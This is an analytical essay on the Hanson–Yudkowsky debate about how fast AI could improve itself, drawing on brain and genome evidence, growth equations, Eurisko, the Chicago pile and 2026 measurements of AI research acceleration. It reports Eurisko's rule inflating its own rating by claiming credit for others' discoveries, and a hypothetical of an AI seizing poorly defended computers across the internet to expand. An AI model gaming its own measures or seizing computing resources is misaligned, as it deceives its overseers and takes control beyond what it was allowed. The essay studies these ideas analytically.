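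Believer has in mind something more like a thousandfold advantage. Skeptic objects that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without achieving anything like that, and that hand axes are unimpressive compared with a dividing cell. Skeptic also asks how brains could build anything without ribosomes, the structures cells use to make proteins. Believer can only answer that they will think of a way. The joke is that even Believer is much too cautious, boldly predicting that in a billion years brains will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade.

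Skeptic then asks why chimpanzees should be left out, since they share 95% of their genome with humans and so should be 95% as good at trading ideas. Skeptic cites the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which two parties can gain from trade even if one is worse at everything. Believer replies that the effort of explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would outweigh anything the chimpanzee could offer in return. Believer has no settled account of why humans became so much more capable, but suggests that learning may compound during childhood, that slightly better abstraction may allow much faster searching, or that a brain may at some point become able to control itself.

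Skeptic's appeal to trade resembles Hanson's argument about AI, and the dialogue is effective against anyone who thinks a forecast is wrong because it sounds absurd. It is not evidence that bold forecasts tend to come true, since Yudkowsky wrote it knowing the outcome. An equally confident Believer who had backed elephants, with their much larger brains, would have been wrong. *How is this not a surface analogy?*, a discussion under LessWrong's copy of the post, includes a fairly modest defense of the comparison, which is that it was mainly meant to show how surprising intelligence would have seemed at the time, and that the arrival of AI would not be like the arrival of humans.

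### Falling up the stairs

Yudkowsky offered an explanation for the gap in "Cascades, Cycles, Insight...", though he called it an "unoriginal guess". A cascade, in his sense, is a series of changes in which each makes the next more likely. Modeling other individuals might have led to better models of oneself, and these might have supported recursion (putting one thought inside another) and therefore language. Language made politics possible, politics rewarded outwitting rivals, and wit then became attractive to mates. In his account, this series never started in chimpanzees. Natural selection, working at a constant pace, "fell up the stairs" in humans because each good change lay close to another.

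Yudkowsky admitted that the order of these steps was hard to recover from fossils and that he had a sample of one. Still, a cascade seems more plausible than a single missing part. As he pointed out, evolution can't build a nearly complete mind and then add the piece that makes it work, because every intermediate creature has to survive and breed.

If a cascade explains the gap between chimpanzees and humans, the change was more gradual than it looks. The many intermediate species between the common ancestor and modern humans have all died out, so only chimpanzees and humans are left to compare. For AI, a cascade would be sudden only if its steps followed one another quickly, whereas adding a missing part could turn a weak system into a powerful one with almost no warning.

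### Hanson's two replies

Hanson attributed the human takeover to chimpanzees' inability to copy human advances. In his comment on the dialogue, he wrote that early humans had stumbled on important improvements to the brain, which could spread only as humans themselves spread because separate species can hardly exchange useful genes. Humans can copy one another, and he had argued in the cases of farming and industry that such copying limits how far the first group pulls ahead. A large difference in outcomes between two species is therefore a poor guide to competition between groups that can learn from one another.

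Yudkowsky answered that an AI would gain mostly by rewriting the way it thinks. He argued that a person could not install an improved brain algorithm, just as an early chimpanzee could not borrow a human gene. Humans can now move genes between species, but only because they first got so far ahead of other animals. Hanson replied that this did not explain why other AIs could not adopt the improvements, and that question became a separate dispute.

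Hanson's other reply concerned diminishing returns. He asked whether anyone had published the finding, which he thought "quite publishable". Yudkowsky did not know of anyone who had looked, but said that the human brain was four times as large as a chimpanzee's, not a thousand times, and that selection on brain genes had not been anything like a thousand times stronger. He considered this enough for his purposes. Hanson said that a factor of four was "far from sufficient" to show that returns did not diminish.

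Hanson was right about this. Determining whether returns diminish requires a scale for intelligence as well as for brain size, and nobody has an intelligence scale that covers both species. Suppose ability rises by one unit each time brain size doubles. A brain four times as large then has two extra units of ability, and each further unit requires adding twice as much brain as the last. On this scale, returns diminish steeply, but the two extra units could still account for the difference between stone hammers and spacecraft if they allowed knowledge to start accumulating.

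The timing of human evolution doesn't settle the matter either. Yudkowsky thought selection on the brain might have become stronger in the human line, and stronger selection can maintain the pace of improvement even as improvements get harder to find. His facts count against an extreme slowdown, in which human intelligence would have needed a brain or genome hundreds of times larger than a chimpanzee's, but they leave a wide range of milder slowdowns possible.

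### Later evidence on brains

At the time of the debate, nobody had published a reliable count of the neurons in a human brain. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues had developed a method of counting cell nuclei in a suspension made from brain tissue, and they published a human count in 2009. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she gives a human average of 86 billion neurons and predicts 28 billion for the chimpanzee, about a threefold difference. In *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), Goriely puts the range of human estimates at 61 to 99 billion, so the ratio could be anywhere from about two to three and a half.

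Herculano-Houzel describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as expected for its size, in the usual proportions. Primates have an advantage over some other mammals, because a rodent with ten times as many neurons needs a brain about 35 times as large, while a primate needs one only 10 or 11 times as large. Energy use per neuron also seems to stay the same as brains grow, at about six kilocalories a day per billion neurons. This mildly supports Yudkowsky's view of returns, since extra neurons did not need much more space or energy on the way to humans. But these findings don't show how much intelligence each extra neuron adds.

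The total number of neurons can't be the whole explanation. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human average. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and only about six billion were elsewhere. The elephant's cerebellum may have so many neurons because of specialized demands of sensation and movement.

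Herculano-Houzel also estimated neuron numbers for extinct relatives of humans, using the volumes of their skulls and the usual primate pattern.

| Species | Estimated neurons |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion |
| *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* | 27–35 billion |
| Early *Homo* species, and *Homo antecessor* | 50–60 billion |
| *Homo erectus* | 62 billion |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals | 76–90 billion |
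| Modern humans | 86 billion on average |

Neurons can't be counted in fossils, so the series depends on the assumption that these species followed the primate pattern. The series fits a cascade better than a sudden final step. The largest increase came with the genus *Homo*, around two million years ago, and brains reached roughly their modern size hundreds of thousands of years before farming began. If there was a threshold in the number of neurons, crossing it did not soon lead to rapid technological progress. The decisive change may have been in how brains were organized, or knowledge may have taken that long to accumulate.

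Diet may also have affected how quickly larger brains evolved. Herculano-Houzel estimates that the roughly 60 billion neurons separating modern humans from an ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain need another 360 kilocalories a day. She thinks it possible that people could get enough energy for such brains only once they cooked. If so, the speed at which brains grew partly reflects diet, not just how hard it was to find better designs.

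Yudkowsky's sixfold figure for the prefrontal cortex depends on what one measures. *The prefrontal cortex*, a review, cites an analysis in which its gray and white matter take up 1.2 to 1.7 times as large a share of the brain in humans as in chimpanzees. As the whole human brain is nearly four times the size of a chimpanzee's, the human prefrontal cortex would be about four and a half to six and a half times as large. *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network* (Amano, Tanabe and Ogihara, 2025), which compared brain scans of ten humans, ten chimpanzees and ten macaques, also found that the prefrontal cortex was proportionally larger in humans.

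Neuron counts give a smaller difference. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (Gabi, Neves et al., 2016) found that the prefrontal region contains about 8% of the cortex's neurons in both humans and other primates. Humans would then have only about three times as many prefrontal neurons as chimpanzees, roughly in line with the rest of the brain. This makes it less likely that evolution crossed a threshold by enlarging one special region, though a change in how the neurons connect remains possible.

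### How much DNA the two species share

The 95% figure no longer describes the whole genome well. Earlier comparisons mostly left out long repetitive stretches that researchers could not assemble. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) reports genomes for six ape species with nearly all of these stretches filled in. Between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome either failed to line up with another species' genome or did not match it one-to-one. The highest figures came from the gorilla, which is less closely related to humans than the chimpanzee is.

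Much of the mismatch between the human and chimpanzee genomes lies in fast-changing repeats, and some of it comes from the limits of the software that aligns the sequences, so it doesn't show that chimpanzees are much less like humans than Yudkowsky thought. By the same kind of measure, the two sets of chromosomes inside a single gorilla differ by almost 14%. In the stretches that line up, single-letter differences between humans and chimpanzees are still rare.

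The percentage was never a good guide to how minds differ, because a few changed genes might matter a great deal even if millions of changed repeats hardly matter. Yudkowsky's observation that humans don't need vastly more genes has held up better. Yoo and colleagues found roughly 22,000 to 24,000 protein-coding genes in each of the apes, with just over a thousand gained, duplicated or lost relative to humans. Other researchers have linked some of the few genes found only in humans to the evolution of the frontal cortex. The new genomes also put the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, close to the few million years he had assumed.

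### What small children can do that apes can't

A year before the debate, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) directly compared human and ape abilities to find out whether humans are more intelligent in general or have a particular talent for learning from others. If humans are more intelligent in general, they should do better at every kind of task. If they have a talent for social learning, young children who have not yet been to school should be ahead of apes on social tasks and about level with them on the rest.

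The researchers tested 105 German children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. Each did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. The physical tasks included following a reward as its hiding place moved, choosing the larger of two quantities, and using a stick to reach a reward. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and solving a problem after watching another person do it.

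| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, trials correct | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social tasks, trials correct | about 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

The chimpanzees beat the children at a few physical tasks, including the one with the stick. A child of that age already has a far larger brain than an adult chimpanzee, so the results count against the idea that a larger brain makes an animal better at everything from the start.

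But these results don't show that human adults lack an advantage in general intelligence. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were still early in their development. The children had been using language for about a year, and a human tested every subject. The tests may also be rather coarse. Macaques and baboons later scored about as well on them as the great apes, despite having much smaller brains. Tests that barely separate baboons from chimpanzees could easily miss real differences in general ability between chimpanzees and humans.

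### Culture as the explanation

Herrmann and colleagues proposed that children use their social skills to learn what their group already knows, and that most of the abilities that set adult humans apart come from this learning. On their account, a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few of these abilities.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made the fullest case for this view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argued that people are not especially good at surviving by their wits, and used stranded explorers as evidence. In the 1840s, Sir John Franklin's expedition became trapped in the ice near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and all 129 men died. Inuit had lived in the area for centuries. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen later spent two winters on the island and did well, having learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel. Franklin's men had human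 brains and years to think, but they lacked knowledge that no individual could have worked out in time.

A small calculation shows how culture could turn a modest change in brains into an enormous change in results. Let *K* be a group's stock of useful knowledge. Suppose that each generation passes on a fraction *r* of it and adds *n* new ideas:

$$K_{\text{next}} = rK + n$$

If each generation adds *n* new ideas and passes on a fraction *r* of what it knows, the stock of ideas levels off at *n*/(1 − *r*). A group that passes on half of its knowledge never has more than 2*n* ideas, while one that passes on 99% reaches 100*n*, even though its members are no more inventive. If existing knowledge also helps people find new ideas, so that each generation adds a further 5% of the stock, knowledge still levels off in a group that passes on 94% of it but grows without limit in a group that passes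 on 96%.

Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) argues that comparing the gap between chimpanzees and humans to the gap between humans and AI is in many ways a "false analogy". On this view, humans went from having essentially no language or cumulative technology to having both. That change can happen only once, so an AI that was much better than people at both would be extending abilities that already exist.

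The cultural account partly supports Hanson. If human power comes from many people sharing knowledge, one exceptional mind may be less formidable than the chimpanzee comparison suggests. Yudkowsky correctly observed in "Hard Takeoff" that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human, but a single human without a culture can do little.

Vinding's account also leaves much of Yudkowsky's argument intact. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have not learned to speak or taken up human culture, so something about the brain had to change first. Judging by the DNA and neuron evidence, that change was fairly small compared with its consequences. There could also be other steps like the one Vinding describes. Programs, unlike people, can copy a trained mind or a lifetime's memories. It is uncertain whether this would amount to another leap, but the fact that the last leap involved language doesn't rule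 it out.

### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano raised a different difficulty in "Takeoff Speeds" (2018). The abilities that make humans so powerful, such as developing technology and accumulating knowledge, did little to help an individual chimpanzee survive, so evolution did little to improve them in chimpanzees. Once selection in the human line began to reward these abilities, they could improve quickly from a very low base. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage. Christiano therefore expected them to produce mediocre artificial engineers well before excellent ones, with no sudden jump from useless to dominant.

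Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this in "Hard Takeoff", where he considered that the crucial change in humans might have been in motivation, such as greater curiosity, which directed existing brainpower to new ends. In that case he would not expect the same jump in AI, but would expect AI to be more effective at an early stage than human history suggests.

The best reply to Christiano is that evolution did not select for mathematics or space travel in humans either. People manage both with brains that evolved for foraging and living in groups, so skill at one set of problems can carry over to very different ones. AI developers select for what they can measure, and a system may acquire other abilities as a by-product. A surprise is therefore plausible in abilities that nobody is testing. The argument is less persuasive for writing software or designing chips, because companies want those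 abilities, train for them and check for them in every new system.

### AI's passage through the human range

In "My Childhood Role Model", a post from earlier in 2008, Yudkowsky argued that the distance from a village idiot to Albert Einstein is tiny compared with the distance from a chimpanzee to either. If so, an AI that reached the bottom of the human range should pass the top soon afterward. AI developers have since built a series of working systems with intermediate abilities. Researchers can test these systems on the same tasks, which they can't do with fossils.

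In 2025 the evaluation group METR published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The researchers timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, then estimated how long a task each AI model could complete with a 50% success rate. The best model of 2019 could complete tasks that take a person a few seconds. By early 2025 the best model could complete tasks that take a person nearly an hour, and the length had doubled about every seven months in between. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, likewise reported in late 2025 that progress had been nearly twice as fast since about April 2024 as it was before.

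Over these years, AI moved through much of the human range very quickly, and its progress sped up. But the gains came through a series of models, each somewhat better than the last, and most developers used much more computing power over time. These measurements look more like a cascade, or a steady search with growing resources, than like the discovery of a single missing part that turned a chimpanzee-level system into a human-level one.

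Averages can hide thresholds in particular kinds of work. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. Raising a system's success rate on each step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of finishing the job from about 12% to about 82%. To someone who needs the whole job done, that improvement may seem sudden, even if the underlying skill rose smoothly.

Yudkowsky expected the real acceleration to begin when an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers, because it could then improve the process that had produced it. This threshold mattered most to him, and it is more specific than general competence. According to the 2026 estimate discussed earlier, the gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the level needed to start this acceleration.

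## Self-improvement as a feedback loop: Eurisko and the first nuclear reactor

Yudkowsky made his main argument for expecting this acceleration in two posts, "Recursive Self-Improvement" on 1 December 2008 and "Hard Takeoff" the next day. He stated his prediction most plainly in the first. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, not years or decades, and he predicted that the AI would become able to quickly produce technology that would take people decades to develop.

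Yudkowsky used "recursive self-improvement" narrowly, for an AI that rewrites the algorithms it thinks with. People often told him that humanity had been doing this for millennia, through farming and science. He replied that using a food surplus to support professional inventors is different from editing one's own source code, and that anyone who expects the two to have similar effects must first admit the difference. He thought editing one's own source code had no precedent, since the process doing the improving had hardly changed since the first replicator.

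The term's meaning has since shifted a little. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) uses it for AI research that needs no human intervention. Today's systems write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments for the companies that build them, but people still set the priorities and judge the results. These systems usually improve their successors rather than themselves, so the loop is much like Yudkowsky's but with a longer delay.

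### Five levels

Yudkowsky sorted the causes behind any solved problem into five levels, with boundaries he called "semi-arbitrary".

| Level | In the human case | Recent history, on Yudkowsky's account |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Natural selection, which built the brain | Roughly constant |
| Cognitive | The brain's own algorithms | Roughly constant for ten thousand years |
| Metaknowledge | Ways of finding things out, such as science | Growing, with some major insights |
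| Knowledge | Facts, such as how gravity works | Growing roughly exponentially |
| Object level | Particular problems, such as building a bridge | Growing exponentially, and faster over the long run |

In a postscript he took back part of the fourth row. He was confident that people had produced more goods since 1938 than in all earlier history, but he was not confident that they had learned more.

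Yudkowsky thought people overlooked the cognitive level because they can't observe it in themselves. They know what they see but not how their visual cortex works. To support his claim that this level is important, he argued that AI researchers had typed large stores of facts into programs that had nothing like the brain's algorithms, and that this work had led to research papers but not to intelligent programs.

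The loop appears when an AI works on a problem that happens to be about itself. If a programmer asks an AI for a chess program, the AI applies what it knows to write one. Suppose the programmer then asks for a better way to store and retrieve memories than some algorithm X. This is another object-level problem, but if the AI's own memory runs on X, it can install the solution in itself, using an object-level result to change the upper levels of the table.

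### The equations and the keyhole

Yudkowsky explained the effect of such a loop with a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. An owner who buys more bonds with it gets compound interest. In general terms, the change is from

$$y = f(t) \qquad \text{to} \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = f(y)$$

In the first equation, *y* depends only on time, while in the second, the growth rate of *y* depends on its current value. For the bond, *y* = *mt* becomes *dy/dt* = *my*, whose solution is the exponential curve *e*<sup>*mt*</sup>.

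Yudkowsky pictured a real self-improving AI as a chain of equations like these, one for each level, with the output of the last feeding into the first. He did not think anyone could solve them, but he concluded that such a chain "should either flatline or blow up". Anything in between would require a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, and he called this the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

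His evidence was the pattern in the table. Constant natural selection had improved brains at a steady or slightly rising pace, and constant brains had produced exponential growth in technology. He couldn't see how feeding the second process back into the first would give progress at a familiar pace. He allowed for small loopholes, such as that all the curves might change just beyond the observed range, or that deliberate design might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution had not.

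### A compiler and Eurisko

Yudkowsky gave two examples of the flatline. One was an optimizing compiler, a program that translates code written by people into machine instructions and optimizes them for speed. If it compiles its own source code, it becomes faster, perhaps by 50%. If it does this again, it gets no faster, because the sped-up compiler still produces the same translation.

Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s and early 1980s, came closer to improving how it worked. It solved problems with heuristics, or rules of thumb, and stored them in the same form as the things they were about, so a rule could apply to other rules or to itself. Lenat used Eurisko to design fleets for a national space-war game tournament, and he won in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organizers changed the game's rules. He reviewed the program's results as it ran,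 discarded the unpromising ones, and gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win.

In Yudkowsky's account, Eurisko improved some of its rules for making rules, and the better rules made a few more improvements, but then progress stalled. He thought this happened because the program's ability was so far below a person's that it couldn't improve itself very much, and because each level offered only a few opportunities for improvement, which it soon used up.

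Lenat found that one of Eurisko's rules had gained a high rating by adding its own name to the credits for other rules' discoveries. A program that improves itself needs some measure of improvement, and raising that measure may be easier than getting better. A compiler can't fail this way because it doesn't choose among changes by their score.

Both examples show that a loop of self-improvement can stall, but they provide little evidence about Yudkowsky's "keyhole", the narrow range of diminishing returns that he thought a soft takeoff would require. Both programs were weak, and weak programs would be expected to run out of improvements whether or not a stronger one would set off an intelligence explosion.

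### What the simplest equation gives

The simplest version of Yudkowsky's equation doesn't produce a choice between stalling and exploding. Let

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = y^r$$

where *y* is the AI's ability and *r* sets how strongly ability feeds back into the speed of progress. Starting from *y* = 1, the solution is *e*<sup>*t*</sup> when *r* is 1, and otherwise

$$y = \left[1 + (1-r)\,t\right]^{1/(1-r)}$$

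| Time | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | about 22,000 | – |

When *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. When *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long. When *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.41 times as long as the last, but ability still rises 2,600-fold by time 100. Ability explodes only when *r* is above 1, but it keeps growing at every value of *r*. Moderate growth occurs across a wide range of values below 1, not in a keyhole.

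The equation produces a stall only if something is added to it, such as a ceiling on how good the design can get. Growth then flattens out as the design nears the ceiling, whatever the value of *r*. The compiler has a very low ceiling of this kind. Yudkowsky agreed that physics sets some limit, but thought the limit made no difference to his forecast if it was far above human brains.

He may also have meant something weaker than the mathematical claim. He wrote that from "our perspective" the result should look like one or the other, which could be a point about timescales. The equation doesn't fix its unit of time, which could be a minute or a century. People would probably call a takeoff soft if ability took between a month and a decade to double, a range of about two powers of ten. Someone whose uncertainty about the unit was spread evenly over twelve powers of ten would give this range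 a chance of about one in six.

This version is more reasonable, but AI researchers are not that ignorant. Their field already advances at a known pace, and machines have been taking over the work one task at a time. While people still do much of the research, total progress is the sum of their contributions and the AI's, so it should start close to the existing trend. The feedback loop might still take over abruptly later.

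It would also be hard to tell from early data which curve growth was following. At time 2, after nearly three doublings, exponents of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 give values of 6.2, 7.4 and 9.3. The curve with exponent 1.1 goes to infinity at time 10.

### The Chicago pile

Yudkowsky's other main illustration, the first nuclear reactor, does have a sharp threshold. The physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues achieved the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction on 2 December 1942, in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. Yudkowsky retold the story in some detail in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

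When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split others. The reaction's growth depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round. Fermi's team stacked bricks of uranium and graphite, and each added layer raised *k* by giving neutrons more chances to hit uranium before escaping. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers, so the team held the reaction back with rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. They then drew one rod out in six-inch steps.

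After each step, the neutron level rose and then leveled off, as it should when *k* is below 1. Each stray neutron starts a chain that dies out after a total of 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, counting itself, which is 100 if *k* is 0.99 and 1,000 if *k* is 0.999. At 3:25 p.m., Fermi had the rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later, after about 14 doublings, or a 16,000-fold increase.

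The pile's *k* was only 1.0006, so a doubling took about 1,155 rounds. Since the doubling time was two minutes, a round lasted about a tenth of a second on average. Most neutrons are prompt, meaning they come out almost at once, but about 0.6% come out later, as the fragments of split atoms break down further. Without these delayed neutrons, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so they limited how fast it could grow. According to Yudkowsky, if prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. At that rate, the same 14 doublings would have taken less than a second and a half.

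A chain reaction's growth rate depends on how much each round yields and how long a round takes. The same is true of self-improvement. An AI that can rewrite its software in minutes has short rounds, while one that needs a new chip factory for its next advance has very long ones. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky called an AI "prompt critical" if it could reinvest its gains quickly without waiting for factories.

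In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky used the pile to show that more resources could set off the loop even if the AI's methods stayed the same. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that has planned fifty years' worth of improvements to itself, so for practical purposes it has stalled. Then it takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or finds paid work and rents a much larger cluster. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would become five. Each later improvement would also run on all the new hardware, much as a neutron in a bigger pile has more uranium to pass through.

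If each improvement to an AI makes possible *k* further improvements on average, the process dies out when *k* is below 1 and keeps growing when *k* is above 1. Eurisko fits the case below 1 well. The threshold at 1 gives Yudkowsky the sharp dividing line that the simple equation lacks, but growth just above it is exponential and can still be slow.

The pile is also an example of people getting through a keyhole on purpose. Engineers run reactors in the narrow band where the reaction depends on delayed neutrons, with *k* no higher than about 1.006, and they hold *k* at almost exactly 1 for months at a time. People can be likely to hit a narrow target if they understand the process and are aiming for it. Yudkowsky answered, in effect, that nobody understood thinking nearly as well as Fermi understood neutrons. He added that an AI might work around whatever was holding it back, whereas uranium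 bricks don't try to push the cadmium rod back out. He also said that he was not arguing by analogy, only starting with a simple process before discussing a complicated one. This seems right, because using the pile to explain what a threshold is doesn't show whether AI has one.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson thought Yudkowsky was treating an ordinary feature of growth as something new. An economy is full of things that improve one another, such as tools that make better tools, and together they usually produce plain exponential growth. Hanson had made a similar point when he opened the November series with a hypothetical company whose tools kept improving each other. In a comment under "Recursive Self-Improvement", he wrote that growth had opened new channels for growth before, and that the issue was how similar those cases were to an AI changing its own design.

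A small example shows when Hanson's generalization holds. Suppose there are two tools, with qualities *x* and *y*, and people use each to improve the other. If the speed at which each improves is proportional to the quality of the other, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ay, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = bx$$

and both end up growing exponentially at the rate √(*ab*). Adding a third tool or a hundredth raises the rate, but the curve is still exponential. Suppose instead that each tool's *percentage* growth rate is proportional to the quality of the other:

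$$\frac{dx}{dt} = axy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = bxy$$

Both then reach infinity in a finite time. The outcome therefore depends on how strongly each factor feeds into the others, not on the number of loops.

Economic history contains both exponential and faster-than-exponential growth. In Kremer's model of population and technology, the growth rate rises in proportion to population, which corresponds to *r* = 2. Roodman's estimate for world product since 10,000 BC corresponds to an *r* of about 1.55. But in the last several decades growth has been roughly exponential or slower, so Hanson's rule describes the recent economy better than the long run. This history also suggests that explosive feedback loops tend to break down before they get very far, which gives his side some support.

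*Is the City-ularity Near?* (Hanson 2010) illustrates the objection with a parody in which designers announce that they are about to discover a theory of cities. They expect each improvement to make their city more attractive and so raise the value of every other improvement, until they can charge trillions for admission and take over the world. Hanson wrote that nobody believes this, because a good city is mostly a matter of "getting lots of details right". He thought that minds were similar, with so many interdependent parts that nobody could know enough to redesign one from scratch.

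How minds compare with cities is an empirical question, and AI has developed in a way that fits neither man's view very well. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the many techniques in modern AI mostly draw on the results of one simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of text. If this is right, a mind does not need thousands of separately designed parts, as Hanson suggested it would. But this training also took enormous amounts of data and computing power, not just the theoretical insight that Yudkowsky emphasized.

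Yudkowsky answered Hanson's comment by saying that this was an importantly different type of loop from earlier ones. He compared extrapolating from those loops to this one with predicting how a bird would fly outside the atmosphere. Hanson could accept that birds need air to fly and still ask how anyone knew that extrapolation would fail here too. To answer him, Yudkowsky needed to estimate how strong the feedback would be.

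### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky made that estimate the central question. He asked what return an AI would get from using its thinking to improve its thinking, whether through more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms. He described three possible answers in terms of *k*.

If *k* is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so *w* units of work might improve an AI by only log(*w*). Reinvesting the gain then achieves almost nothing. With base-10 logarithms and 1,000 units of work, the first gain is 3 units, and adding those to the original 1,000 raises the gain to 3.0013. In this scenario, building an artificial genius might be possible but not worth the money.

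If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion", which Yudkowsky described as roughly Hanson's view. No single AI matters much compared with billions of people, so machines gradually take over more of the world's work and the whole economy speeds up. If *k* is well above 1 and the rounds are short, the result is an "intelligence explosion". An AI rewrites its software or obtains far more hardware, and by the time it runs out of quick improvements, it is clever enough to develop new manufacturing technology.

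The 2013 report is more cautious than the posts. In 2008 Yudkowsky had been tempted to say that history ruled out the middle course, but in the report he presented it as one of several positions people might hold. He also warned that the three cases combined several independent questions into a single scale. He proposed that each side write down its assumed curve of returns and say which historical observations would refute it. The philosopher David Chalmers had stated the crucial assumption more simply, as the claim that a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design.

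Even that assumption doesn't determine how fast AI would improve. Suppose each AI designs a successor 10% better than itself. If every generation takes a year, the result is steady growth of 10% a year. If each generation also works 10% faster than the last, infinitely many generations fit into eleven years.

Economists and AI researchers have since tried to measure the return for software research, and the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 quoted earlier can serve as the exponent in the simple equation. Let *R* be all the research done so far, and suppose that AIs running on a fixed stock of chips do all further research. If their effective number is proportional to *R*<sup>*r*</sup>, then

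$$\frac{dR}{dt} = R^r$$

which is the equation in the table, with research in place of ability. Taking as the unit of time how long the first automated workforce would need to match all earlier research, the curve reaches infinity after 1/(*r* − 1) units. That is five units at 1.2 and about 1.1 units at 1.9.

The result depends on what research requires. If experiments matter as much as researchers and the supply of chips is fixed, effort might grow only with the square root of the workforce. The exponent is then *r*/2, which is below the threshold for every value of *r* from 1.2 to 1.9. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need, which would offset some of this. Much of the disagreement about whether software alone could produce an intelligence explosion is about this adjustment to the exponent.

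Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examined another possible bias. Some algorithms help only a little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones, so past estimates may attribute gains to research that depended on growing computing power. Those gains would shrink if computing power stayed fixed. Davidson accepted that this weakens the case for an explosion, but thought the effect was small if companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, as they probably do. He asked them to publish the data needed to check this.

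### Measurements of the loop in 2026

By late 2026, researchers could look for the loop directly in the companies that build AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's internal data. Its main finding was that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the speedup, and it had seen no strong diminishing returns. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

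Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling implies a much larger increase in research labor. (Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment.) Capabilities depend on computing power as well as algorithms, so if computing power grew no faster than before, algorithms must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labor, so labor must have increased four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelvefold.

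On these figures the feedback loop exists, but with sharply diminishing returns, since ten times the labor gives only twice the progress. Cotra still thought the loop could compound extremely quickly. Whether it does depends on how much more labor each new model adds, which can't be determined from a single year's doubling.

AI's contribution may not have been the main cause of Anthropic's speedup. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when coding agents were still too weak to explain it. The usual explanation was a new kind of training that taught models to reason at length. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup until late 2025. So each company had sped up once, by about the same factor, and Anthropic's speedup might just be a delayed version of OpenAI's.

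Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives this some support. Epoch AI fit several curves to four measures of capability, including a hyperbola that runs to infinity, and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. The best fit for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and a shallower one for the rest. A new technique would produce that pattern, whereas a strengthening feedback loop should make the line keep bending upward.

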